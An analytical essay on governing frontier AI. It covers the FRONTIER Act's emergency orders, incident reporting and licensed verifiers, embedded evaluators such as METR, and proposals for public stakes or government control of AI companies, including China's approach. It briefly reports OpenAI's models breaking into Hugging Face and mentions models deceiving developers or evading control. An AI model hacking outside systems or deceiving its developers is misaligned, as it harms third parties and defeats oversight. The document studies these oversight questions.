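The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's release, internal use, or further development, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

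The process has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
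3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately break an order face up to 10 years in prison.

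The bill's weak point is its standard of proof. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending, and the bill sets no minimum probability of disaster. Different Secretaries could therefore act at very different thresholds, from a one percent chance to an attack already under way.

Anthropic's October draft would require the government to convince a judge before restricting a model. The company's June framework had already listed court enforcement among its options, but it also suggested fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary restrictions that would lapse if no court upheld them. These approaches differ in who bears the risk while the facts are uncertain. If a judge has to agree first, the public is exposed to a dangerous model during the case, which could take months, as Anthropic's own suit over the supply chain risk designation did. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may lose weeks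 of sales from a harmless model. For harms on the scale the bill describes, wrongly restricting a harmless model is a much less serious mistake than leaving a dangerous one available, provided that a court can correct it soon afterwards.

A kill switch is a separate idea because it concerns whether anyone can shut a model down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install one but let them decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill on September 16, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that problem because its computing threshold limits it to the large underlying models, not every product that uses AI.

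### Incident reporting

Reporting laws rely on the company to recognize that something reportable has happened. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives are in immediate danger. New York also allows 72 hours, while California and Anthropic's June framework allow 15 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million a day, and the developer could contest the claim.

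The definition of a reportable incident matters more here than the reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, counts any loss of control of a frontier model, while Anthropic's framework, like California's law, counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the FRONTIER Act, but perhaps not under Anthropic's framework, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

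Even the stricter rule would not have produced a quick report, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned that its models were responsible, about a week after the event. The bill partly addresses this delay by letting members of the public file reports too, so Hugging Face could have alerted the government. Officials must review every report from a developer, but the bill does not specify what they should do next.

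### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private verifiers for the largest companies. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would have access to unredacted documents, systems and staff. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier another seven to say whether they were good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but could not itself stop the model.

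Supporters think private specialists can keep up with the technology better than officials. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the arrangement because the department would step in only in an emergency. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licenses if their work failed in practice. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry critics of an earlier draft, who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime."

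Verifiers would apply a permissive test, under which a company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several diseases could therefore pass despite a chance of disaster that no aviation regulator would accept. The verifier would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

Verifiers would also depend on their customers. The bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry, but each developer chooses its own verifier, so a lenient one might win more business. Anthropic's June framework offers a better arrangement, in which a government agency would rate evaluators on the rigor of their work and could assign the best ones to companies at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Anthropic's October draft does not even require evaluators to hold a license.

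### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits twice a year will miss much of what happens between visits. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, would get access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Amodei's plan had offered desks, badges and company laptops. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators' job is to check that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

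OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each sees what is within the scope it agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first results show both the value of this access and its limits. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public would not have learned this from Anthropic's own publications. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That reason may well be sound, but outsiders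 cannot check it.

Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. No regulator ordered these arrangements, so a company can end them as its contract allows, and nobody could make it take the evaluators back. METR does not depend on any single company to survive, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It has also had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for public models, and evaluators with company laptops would be an attractive target for spies. A statute could make access a legal duty, so that companies could not end it on their own, and let the government decide disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act does something close to this for its licensed verifiers, whose unredacted reports the Commerce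 Department can demand.

### Liability

Under liability law, victims can sue after they are harmed, and courts can decide the case without a regulator. The evidence is an actual injury instead of a forecast, either side can appeal, and the penalty is compensation for the loss. The FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so people could still sue a developer. Anthropic's June framework says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from such suits.

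The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost its systems to a verified model could not sue the verifier. Some protection makes sense, because few organizations would risk auditing a frontier company if one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, the only penalty a careless verifier would face is the possible loss of its license.

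### Capture, delay and political misuse

The FRONTIER Act's expensive duties apply only to companies that have already spent billions. This is mostly the opposite of what Stigler's followers would expect, which is for the largest companies to write rules that keep competitors out. The greater danger is that industry keeps the rules weak. The critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but never lower it. Dangerous models may fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. For this reason, Anthropic accepted the same threshold only as a starting point when it endorsed California's law. The company's June framework uses a threshold one-tenth as high and proposes a yearly review.

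Delay is a more serious objection. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while," and by late September the talks had stalled. Even after enactment, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Once the first suitable license was issued, the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier, which would then have up to six months to report. The first reports might arrive two years after the president signed the bill. The Secretary would have the emergency power from the first day, but for much of that time would have to use it without the verifiers' evidence. Once the system was running, though, a provisional order could take effect within hours, so the companies' pace would matter much less.

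State laws could fill some of that gap, but the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. A California law on AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, would probably be at risk too. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals. Neither the FRONTIER Act, which has a higher threshold, nor Anthropic's own October draft meets that standard.

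Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because an administration could use the power to stop a dangerous model to punish an unfriendly company. One valuable safeguard in the FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. But an administration could still restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as export control or procurement policy. The bill also lets the Secretary choose the official who licenses verifiers and judge the company's first appeal.

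The larger gap is in court review of provisional orders. Until there is a final order, a company can challenge only the constitutionality of the law or of the Secretary's authority, not the evidence. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no judge ever reviews the evidence for it. A hostile administration could ruin a product launch this way, although it would have to inform Congress within three days and could not repeat the order on the same facts. Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and would require it to treat equally capable models alike. Congress could add those limits to the FRONTIER Act and let a judge review a provisional order within days while it stays in force, which would protect companies without delaying the public's protection until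 a trial.

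## The case for public ownership or a government-run project

A law like the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a dangerous release, but the company would still decide what to train, whom to hire and how much to spend on safety. Its shareholders would keep the profits. OpenAI has suggested giving the public a small share of those profits, while Senator Sanders wants the public to hold half of the stock, with voting rights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the government will have to take charge of the most advanced research itself.

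### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The company calls this and its other proposals "early and exploratory." The reasoning, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, is that as machines do more of the work, wages shrink and more income goes to whoever owns the machines, so people who live on wages need to own some of them too. The fund would invest both in companies that develop AI and in those that use it, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

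Sam Altman had raised a similar idea with the Trump administration early in 2025, the Miami Herald reports. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by July 2026 OpenAI executives had suggested that each leading American AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. President Trump had already spoken warmly of such a plan, describing the public becoming "a partner" with the companies and predicting that people would like AI better as a result (Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026).

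Governments usually give something in return for shares in a company. India's government, for example, expected 1 to 2 percent of the AI company Sarvam after paying 40 percent of its computing bill for six months. The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies* contrasts that deal with OpenAI's offer. It cites Financial Times sources who thought OpenAI mainly wanted good relations with the administration before its stock market listing. The offer would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but it is unclear what OpenAI would expect in return.

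The money would be modest unless other companies joined. OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, so 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. By October, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The table shows what different stakes would be worth, and what each person in a population of about 342 million would receive if a fund paid out 5 percent of its value every year.

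| Stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $10 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $2,340 | $117 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

The $800 billion estimate, from Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, covers Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10 percent annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and have no shares left. Social Security alone will need an extra $2.6 trillion by 2032. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which keeps its capital and uses its returns to help fund the budget.

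The talks had produced no announced deal by late November. In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to CNA's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. In a TIME interview published on October 1, Trump said he would not nationalize the AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November he said something similar about Nvidia, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still gave the July talks as the latest news on OpenAI. That month OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing. In Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*, Kate Brennan of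 the AI Now Institute objects that his plan would not oblige companies to share the wealth they gain from automation.

A president cannot set up the fund alone. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Cato's Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create one. Under the Constitution, the Treasury also cannot spend money without an appropriation, so payments to households would need a law even if OpenAI donated its shares. Congress would have to establish the fund, authorize it to hold company stock, decide who votes the shares, and appropriate money for the payments.

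Congress has been considering a narrower measure in the Senate's defense bill for 2027. Until 2037, it would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI developers. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake without such a law. Only 15 of those deals had fully closed.

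### Half of the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies of half their stock, paid in shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, he argues that companies built AI from humanity's shared knowledge and the creations of tens of millions of people, so the public has a claim to the wealth AI produces. He also says the public "must have the ability to slow it down," so he wants voting shares, whereas OpenAI's proposal is about money.

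According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts, including data center and robotics companies. They would owe the shares 90 days after the law passed. A company with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have to split them off within the same 90 days, and Leddy adds that the separated companies could not share officers or directors.

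A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One member would bring expertise in AI safety and another would represent labor. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but these goals can conflict. For example, delaying a model's release might improve public safety but reduce the fund's value.

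Half of the votes would let the commission block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. At some companies it might get less power. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business regardless of how much stock it holds, so half of the ordinary stock would not give the commission control. The tax would take interests "in exact proportion" to those outstanding, but it is unclear how Anthropic could hand over half of its single Class F share, which carries most of the votes. Congress would need to rewrite these special rights explicitly.

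The yearly payment could also erode public control. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its market value each year, but fast-growing AI companies may pay few or no dividends. If the fund raised all the money by selling shares, its holding would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after ten. The commission would lose its blocking power in the first year. A law meant to give the public lasting control would have to bar the fund from selling its voting shares, even if that meant smaller payments.

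DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska funded their wealth funds from resources they already owned or controlled, while this fund would start by taking private property. Sanders tries to answer this with his claim about humanity's collective knowledge, but that claim would apply equally to many other products. Mollenkamp (2026) observed in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats won Congress in the November midterms, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

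### A project run by the government

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compared leaving that work to a startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He expected that once AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they would make perhaps a decade of progress in a year or less. During that year, somebody would have to decide whether to trust each new system, with little evidence and a foreign rival close behind. He thought an elected government, with courts, a legislature and a military chain of command, had a better claim to make those decisions than a chief executive. He also thought private companies could not protect their models and research secrets from Chinese spies.

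In Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would gain control of the companies through contracts and security rules, so it would not necessarily buy them. He suggested that they might stay private but build what the Defense Department orders, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or that they might more or less voluntarily join a single national effort. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve the money.

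In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their orders its highest priority rating. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Energy Department to train scientific models on federal data in cooperation with private companies, but leaves those companies in charge of their own frontier models.

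The original Manhattan Project is some evidence that a state can direct work it could not do alone. The Army owned the plants and set the goal, while DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project is much weaker evidence that government secrecy works, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949.

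Money also gives a government less of an advantage than it did in the 1940s. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that Manhattan Project spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of US economic output. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year. Anthropic alone has $70.7 billion of purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027. A new public laboratory would have to compete with several companies spending at this rate for the same chips and researchers. A government project would therefore probably have to take in existing companies, as Aschenbrenner expected.

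The government would need a law to take over AI companies without their consent. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The government would also owe the owners fair compensation. At $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost as much as nearly seven years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. Contracts would be much cheaper, but a company could refuse them unless Congress or existing emergency laws gave officials the power to make it accept. Supporters also have to reckon with the danger of putting so much power in one project.

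### What Washington has done with its stakes

The US government already owns shares in several companies, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In August 2025 the government bought nearly 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder, according to SAN. Apart from the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, the government has very little power as an owner. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

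Officials gave up some control over Intel to get its shares. Most of the $8.9 billion was grant money that the government had already promised the company, and the Commerce Department dropped the project milestones attached to some of it, though it kept limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the deal for failing to secure worker protections that went with the grants. In exchange, taxpayers got shares that rose sharply in value. By the summer of 2026 Trump was boasting that the stake was worth over $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the deal, and he stopped afterwards. A president can pressure a company when the government owns none of it, and may become friendlier once the government does.

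The Pentagon got more of what it wanted from MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It invested $400 million in July 2025 for an effective 15 percent stake, including a ten-year right to buy more stock, but the important terms were in the accompanying contracts. The Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years and promised to buy the magnets from a new factory, and MP Materials stopped selling its ore to China. Those contracts could have achieved the same result without the Pentagon taking a stake.

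The U.S. government gained power over U.S. Steel without investing in it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share. The share pays no dividend, but the company needs the president's consent to close certain plants, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer jobs abroad or cut its promised investment. The president can also appoint one director. Three months after the purchase, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. It abandoned the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it that Trump would use his veto.

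A 5 percent non-voting stake in OpenAI would resemble the Intel deal and give officials no way to stop a dangerous release. An AI golden share could let them veto releasing a model, publishing its weights or moving computing power abroad, and the company would give up no equity. (Beijing holds such shares in some Chinese internet companies.) But the veto would cover only the decisions named in the agreement. The Granite City veto worked because the agreement named plant closures. Whoever drafts an AI golden share would have to guess which decisions will matter several years from now.

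The rescues of 2008 and 2009 gave Washington far larger holdings. After the two carmakers went through bankruptcy, the Treasury owned about 61 percent of General Motors and 10 percent of Chrysler. Yet officials made their biggest decisions before the government owned either stake. In March 2009, when it was still only a lender, President Obama's auto task force made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. The task force also told Chrysler to find a partner, which led to its merger with Fiat. Both companies would have run out of cash if they had refused.

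As majority owner of GM, the Treasury could have decided which cars to build and which factories to keep. Instead, it chose most of the new directors and then limited itself to voting on directors and major transactions. Members of Congress still intervened. Representative Barney Frank persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts, and lawmakers gave a right to arbitration to dealers that the automakers had dropped.

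Even a commanding stake gives a government limited control over a company, as the rescue of the insurer AIG showed. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, officials replaced its chief executive, and the government received almost 80 percent of the company, in shares held by three independent trustees. Six months later AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to employees of the unit whose trades had nearly destroyed it. The president was furious, but AIG had signed contracts promising the bonuses, and the change of ownership did not cancel them.

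The government eventually made about $23 billion on AIG and lost about $11 billion on GM. The legal basis for the AIG stake remains unsettled. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

In these rescues, officials got more control from a company's need for cash than from their shareholder votes. That matters for AI companies, which spend heavily and depend on continued investment. A plan under which the companies donate shares would not be a bailout, although Fortune (2026) called a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer." But if one of the companies later needed a rescue, the government could set conditions that a 5 percent shareholder could not demand.

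### Why ownership might make AI safer

The most careful argument for public ownership comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. A government can provide a service with its own employees or hire a private contractor. The choice matters mainly because contracts cannot specify everything important, and whoever owns the facility decides what the contract leaves out. Economists call this power a residual control right.

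In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but does damage worth *b(e)* to quality. Improvements are worth *β(i)*. Society does best if the manager maximizes

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A private owner keeps all the savings from cutting costs. To be paid for an improvement, though, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximizes

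*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*.

The owner's calculation no longer includes the damage *b(e)*, so the owner cuts costs too far. The owner also does too little to improve quality, because half of the benefit goes to someone else.

A public employee needs the government's approval for any change, so the damage counts again. But the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. The employee receives only a fraction of the gain and maximizes

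*(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*,

where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the employee is easier to replace. This manager has no reason to make harmful cuts, but not much reason to invent anything either.

Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would save an AI developer $1 billion and cause $3 billion of expected harm to other people. A private owner would gain $1 billion, and so would skip the tests. A public manager with *λ* = 0.5 would receive a quarter of the net result, a loss of $500 million, and so would run the tests. Suppose instead that a better safety method would cost $400 million to develop and be worth $1 billion. The private owner would receive half the benefit, $500 million, and so would develop it. The public manager would receive only $250 million, and so would not develop it. These sums are unrealistic for a civil servant's pay, but the incentives work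 the same way at any scale.

Hart and his colleagues concluded that public ownership is best where cost-cutting can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent, and where innovation matters less. Their main example was prisons. A contractor can save money by hiring fewer or less experienced guards, and no contract can specify exactly how a guard should use force. They thought the case for public provision was even stronger for police and armed forces, but they favored private companies for weapons production because innovation matters so much in that field.

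Frontier AI resembles both prisons and weapons production. Some safety requirements are easy to write down, such as a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but no contract can specify how hard a company should investigate a strange result, or when its staff should stop believing a reassuring explanation. Competition will not fix this either, because much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. These features favor public ownership. But making advanced AI safe also requires new research, and most of the people who do it work for the companies. A government that took over a developer and gave its researchers weaker incentives might prevent some reckless releases but also slow the discovery of safer methods.

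The theory is about control, so it doesn't support a passive 5 percent stake. It gives some support to Sanders's commission and more to a government-run project. It also suggests a less drastic option, the FRONTIER Act's power to halt a release. That power is a residual control right over one decision, because the Secretary could use it against a danger that nobody had foreseen when Congress wrote the law. A private company regulated this way would keep most of its incentive to innovate. But it would still decide how much effort to put into safety before anyone outside noticed a problem, and only an owner could change that directly.

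The model also assumes that the government cares about the harm *b(e)*. Hart and his colleagues discuss corruption and patronage as complications, but an administration can also want faster progress. If Trump, who opposes AI regulation, controlled OpenAI, he might have it release models sooner. Public ownership would make AI safer only if the officials in charge cared more about safety than the present owners do, and the government would still hold its shares after the administration changed.

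### The owner as regulator

The most common objection to a public stake is that it would compromise the government's judgment. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, who told NOTUS that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time." NOTUS had broken the news of the talks in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House had just asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give officials a financial interest in such decisions.

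A 5 percent public stake in OpenAI would give the government only a small direct financial interest. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per resident. The corporate income tax already gives it a larger claim on companies, 21 percent of their taxable profits, and people don't usually conclude that the government can't regulate them. Under Sanders's plan, however, a 10 percent fall in AI shares would cost the public $700 billion, or about $2,000 per resident. Voters who had come to rely on a yearly check would notice that loss, and so would the officials deciding on a model's release.

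A small stake could still distort decisions, because politicians respond to more than money. Taxes come from every profitable company, but a stake in one company gains value when the government harms its competitors. A president who boasts about the Intel investment might not want to announce a decision that would lower OpenAI's share price. If all the leading companies contributed equally, officials would have less reason to favor one over another, but they would still have a reason to protect all of them from newcomers and strict rules. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that an incentive to help the companies grow would fit Trump's existing preference for light regulation.

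Kalash accepts that the conflict is real and proposes ways to limit it. Governments would hold small non-voting stakes or warrants (rights to buy shares later). The returns would go to a separate AI fund instead of the general budget, so no department would depend on them. Kalash also wants firewalls between the fund and the regulators, and rules so that a public stake never protects a company from lawsuits, antitrust cases or safety regulation.

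Non-voting shares would prevent officials from using votes to demand jobs in a particular district or friendlier answers from a chatbot. They would do nothing about the government's temptation to go easy on the company, and they would leave the public with a financial interest in risky decisions that it could not influence as a shareholder. A separate manager for the shares, like AIG's three trustees, could keep politicians from trading or voting them. But an official who worked for the administration and could see the share price would still decide whether a model was safe to release.

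The firewall therefore has to protect the regulator more than the fund. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons whenever they approve a model despite an evaluator's warning, which would at least make favoritism visible. It could also have the fund own companies that use AI as well as those that make it, as OpenAI's April paper proposed. A broad fund would lose money if a model crippled banks or hospitals, so its interests would be closer to the public's than those of a fund that owned only AI developers.

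## The Chinese government's case for directing AI development

The American proposals for oversight or public ownership would give the government power over a few AI companies. Chinese leaders think the Communist Party should set the direction of the whole economy, and AI is one of the technologies they most want to direct. They still expect private companies to build most of the leading models. They argue that a party-state can coordinate those companies, their investors, the power grid and their customers for decades, which a market would not do on its own.

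### Development and security

Article 3 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security." In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces this pairing to 2014, when President Xi Jinping called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Chinese has one word for both safety and security, so "security" here can cover a leaked database, a forbidden political opinion or an AI system that escapes human control.

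The principle includes no rule for cases where development and security conflict. While writing the rules in 2023, officials shifted toward development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Article 3 was one of three pro-business articles that appeared only in the final version. The rules also exempt companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a dangerous model kept for internal use is not covered.

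Xi gave his most detailed speech on AI on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), his four points were openness and innovation, including support for open source; the need for AI to be "secure and controllable"; respect for different civilizations; and global governance with an important role for the United Nations. He described Chinese policy as an interplay between "an efficient market and a well-functioning government," and near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control."

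Some observers took Xi's line on open source as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. Sheehan, who had expected something stronger, thinks it repeats Beijing's 2023 position (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026). Xi also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan thinks may leave room for a different policy later. Webster agrees that Beijing has not decided how to balance open models against control.

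### Why the state should coordinate

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that fitting AI to medical procedures and regulations takes months or years, so a hospital cannot install a chatbot and immediately use it for diagnosis. An investor who needs a quick return will not pay for that work, a developer may not begin it without a customer, and a power company has little reason to build lines for a data center that may never open. Each of these decisions is sensible, but together they leave the hospital without an AI system. A government that controls the largest banks, the grid and the big public hospitals can in principle make them all start at the same time.

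AI Plus is China's main policy for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 (State Council, 2025). The policy aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its longer-term goal is a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Officials are to coordinate data, computing power, electricity and networks, build up long-term investment ("patient capital"), and use government purchasing to create demand. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, oversees the work. The adoption targets are easier to meet than they look because the policy counts AI-enabled phones and computers as smart devices, so China could reach 90 percent without much change in how its factories or hospitals work.

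In the current five-year plan, the government promises to study the construction of very large computing clusters, to plan them together with green electricity, and to monitor and schedule computing power nationwide (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, EUCLERA's English translation). But the plan also gives the market "the decisive role in resource allocation" and calls for companies to lead technological innovation. This differs from the central planning that Hayek attacked, because officials choose the industry and pay part of the cost but leave companies to choose the designs and compete for customers. Hayek's objection applies more strongly to local officials' decisions about which companies to fund.

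The best evidence for Beijing's long-term planning comes from earlier industries. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* concludes that the results of Made in China 2025, a 2015 manufacturing plan, matched its ambitions "to a striking degree," though China did not achieve all of them. But much of that plan concerned products that foreign companies already made, such as cars and ships. Officials have no existing example to copy for the AI-run economy they want by 2035.

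### What companies receive and what they owe

Much of the money comes through guidance funds, which are government funds that invest in industries the state wants to grow, usually through other funds. They had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of commitments by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That total covers every industry and includes money promised but not yet paid in. In January 2025 two ministries created a separate fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI alone, focused on young companies. Less than a year later the government launched a broader venture fund of 100 billion yuan.

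The AI fund has invested slowly. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a repost from an investment newsletter, traces only about 5.4 billion yuan of investment in the fund's first 21 months, or 9 percent of its capital. The fund has never published its holdings, so the real figure may be higher. By this count, the fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and led a funding round at Moonshot that raised more than $3.5 billion.

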